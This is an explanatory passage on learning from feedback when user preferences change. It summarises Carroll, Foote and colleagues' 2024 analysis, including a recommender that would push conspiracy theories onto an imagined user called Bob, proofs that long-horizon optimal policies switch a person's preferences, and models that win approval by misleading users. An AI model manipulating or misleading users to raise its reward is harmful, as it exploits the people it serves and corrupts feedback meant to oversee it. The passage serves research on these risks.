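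If a user changes their mind, feedback that was correct when they gave it can leave the model further from the new target than no feedback would have. In the four-answer example, three correct rejections lowered the divergence from 1.204 to 0.386. Suppose the user then decides that W₁ is the only acceptable answer after all. Its probability has fallen from 50% in the original model to 15%, so the divergence from the new target is 1.875, compared with 0.693 for the original model.

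With a moving reference and exact updates, the effect of feedback lasts until new feedback reverses it. At β = 1, for example, ten rejections lower an answer's odds by a factor of 22,000. When updates are anchored to a fixed reference, the effect of old feedback fades, as old errors do. This helps a model follow changing preferences, but it also weakens the effect of feedback that is still valid.

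### When the model moves the target

A shift can also be negative, so a falling divergence may mean that the user has moved towards the model. If the model in the four-answer example persuades the user at the outset to accept W₁, the probability of an acceptable answer rises from 30% to 80% and the divergence falls from 1.204 to 0.223. Rejecting W₁ could not lower the divergence by that much, even if the update removed W₁ entirely.

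In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem with an imaginary user called Bob. A recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he dislikes. If it does, he becomes a believer and wants more of them, but if it stops, he returns to his original views. The first exposure earns a reward of −100 and each later one earns +100. The system's best behaviour depends on which version of Bob judges it.

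| Whose judgement counts | Optimal behaviour |
|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | Show conspiracy theories, if the system plans more than two steps ahead |
| Bob at the start | Never show them if he starts as a sceptic; always show them if he starts as a believer |
| Bob at the end | Show them, even when planning a single step |
| Every possible Bob must be at least as well off as without the system | Do nothing |

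Carroll and colleagues prove that the first result extends beyond Bob's case. They consider settings in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and the system can irreversibly switch them from one to the other. If the long-run average reward after the switch is higher than the best available without it, every policy that is optimal over a long enough horizon makes the switch.

Shorter planning removes some of these incentives but creates others. A system that optimises only one step ahead may choose clickbait, which gets attention now but loses the user's trust later. ROSA also optimises only one turn ahead, so its updates are not chosen to change the user over a conversation, but they can still favour an answer that gets immediate approval by misleading the user.

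Using the person's initial preferences is not safe either. In another of the paper's examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he becomes.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either allows undesirable influence or can be so cautious that the system does almost nothing. They doubt that a single definition of optimal behaviour exists when preferences change, but point out that people often help one another acceptably without one.

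They also observe that ordinary RLHF resembles the objective that relies on Bob's judgement at the end, because raters judge a response after reading it. The resemblance is even closer when users compare whole conversations, because they judge using the preferences they have after those conversations.
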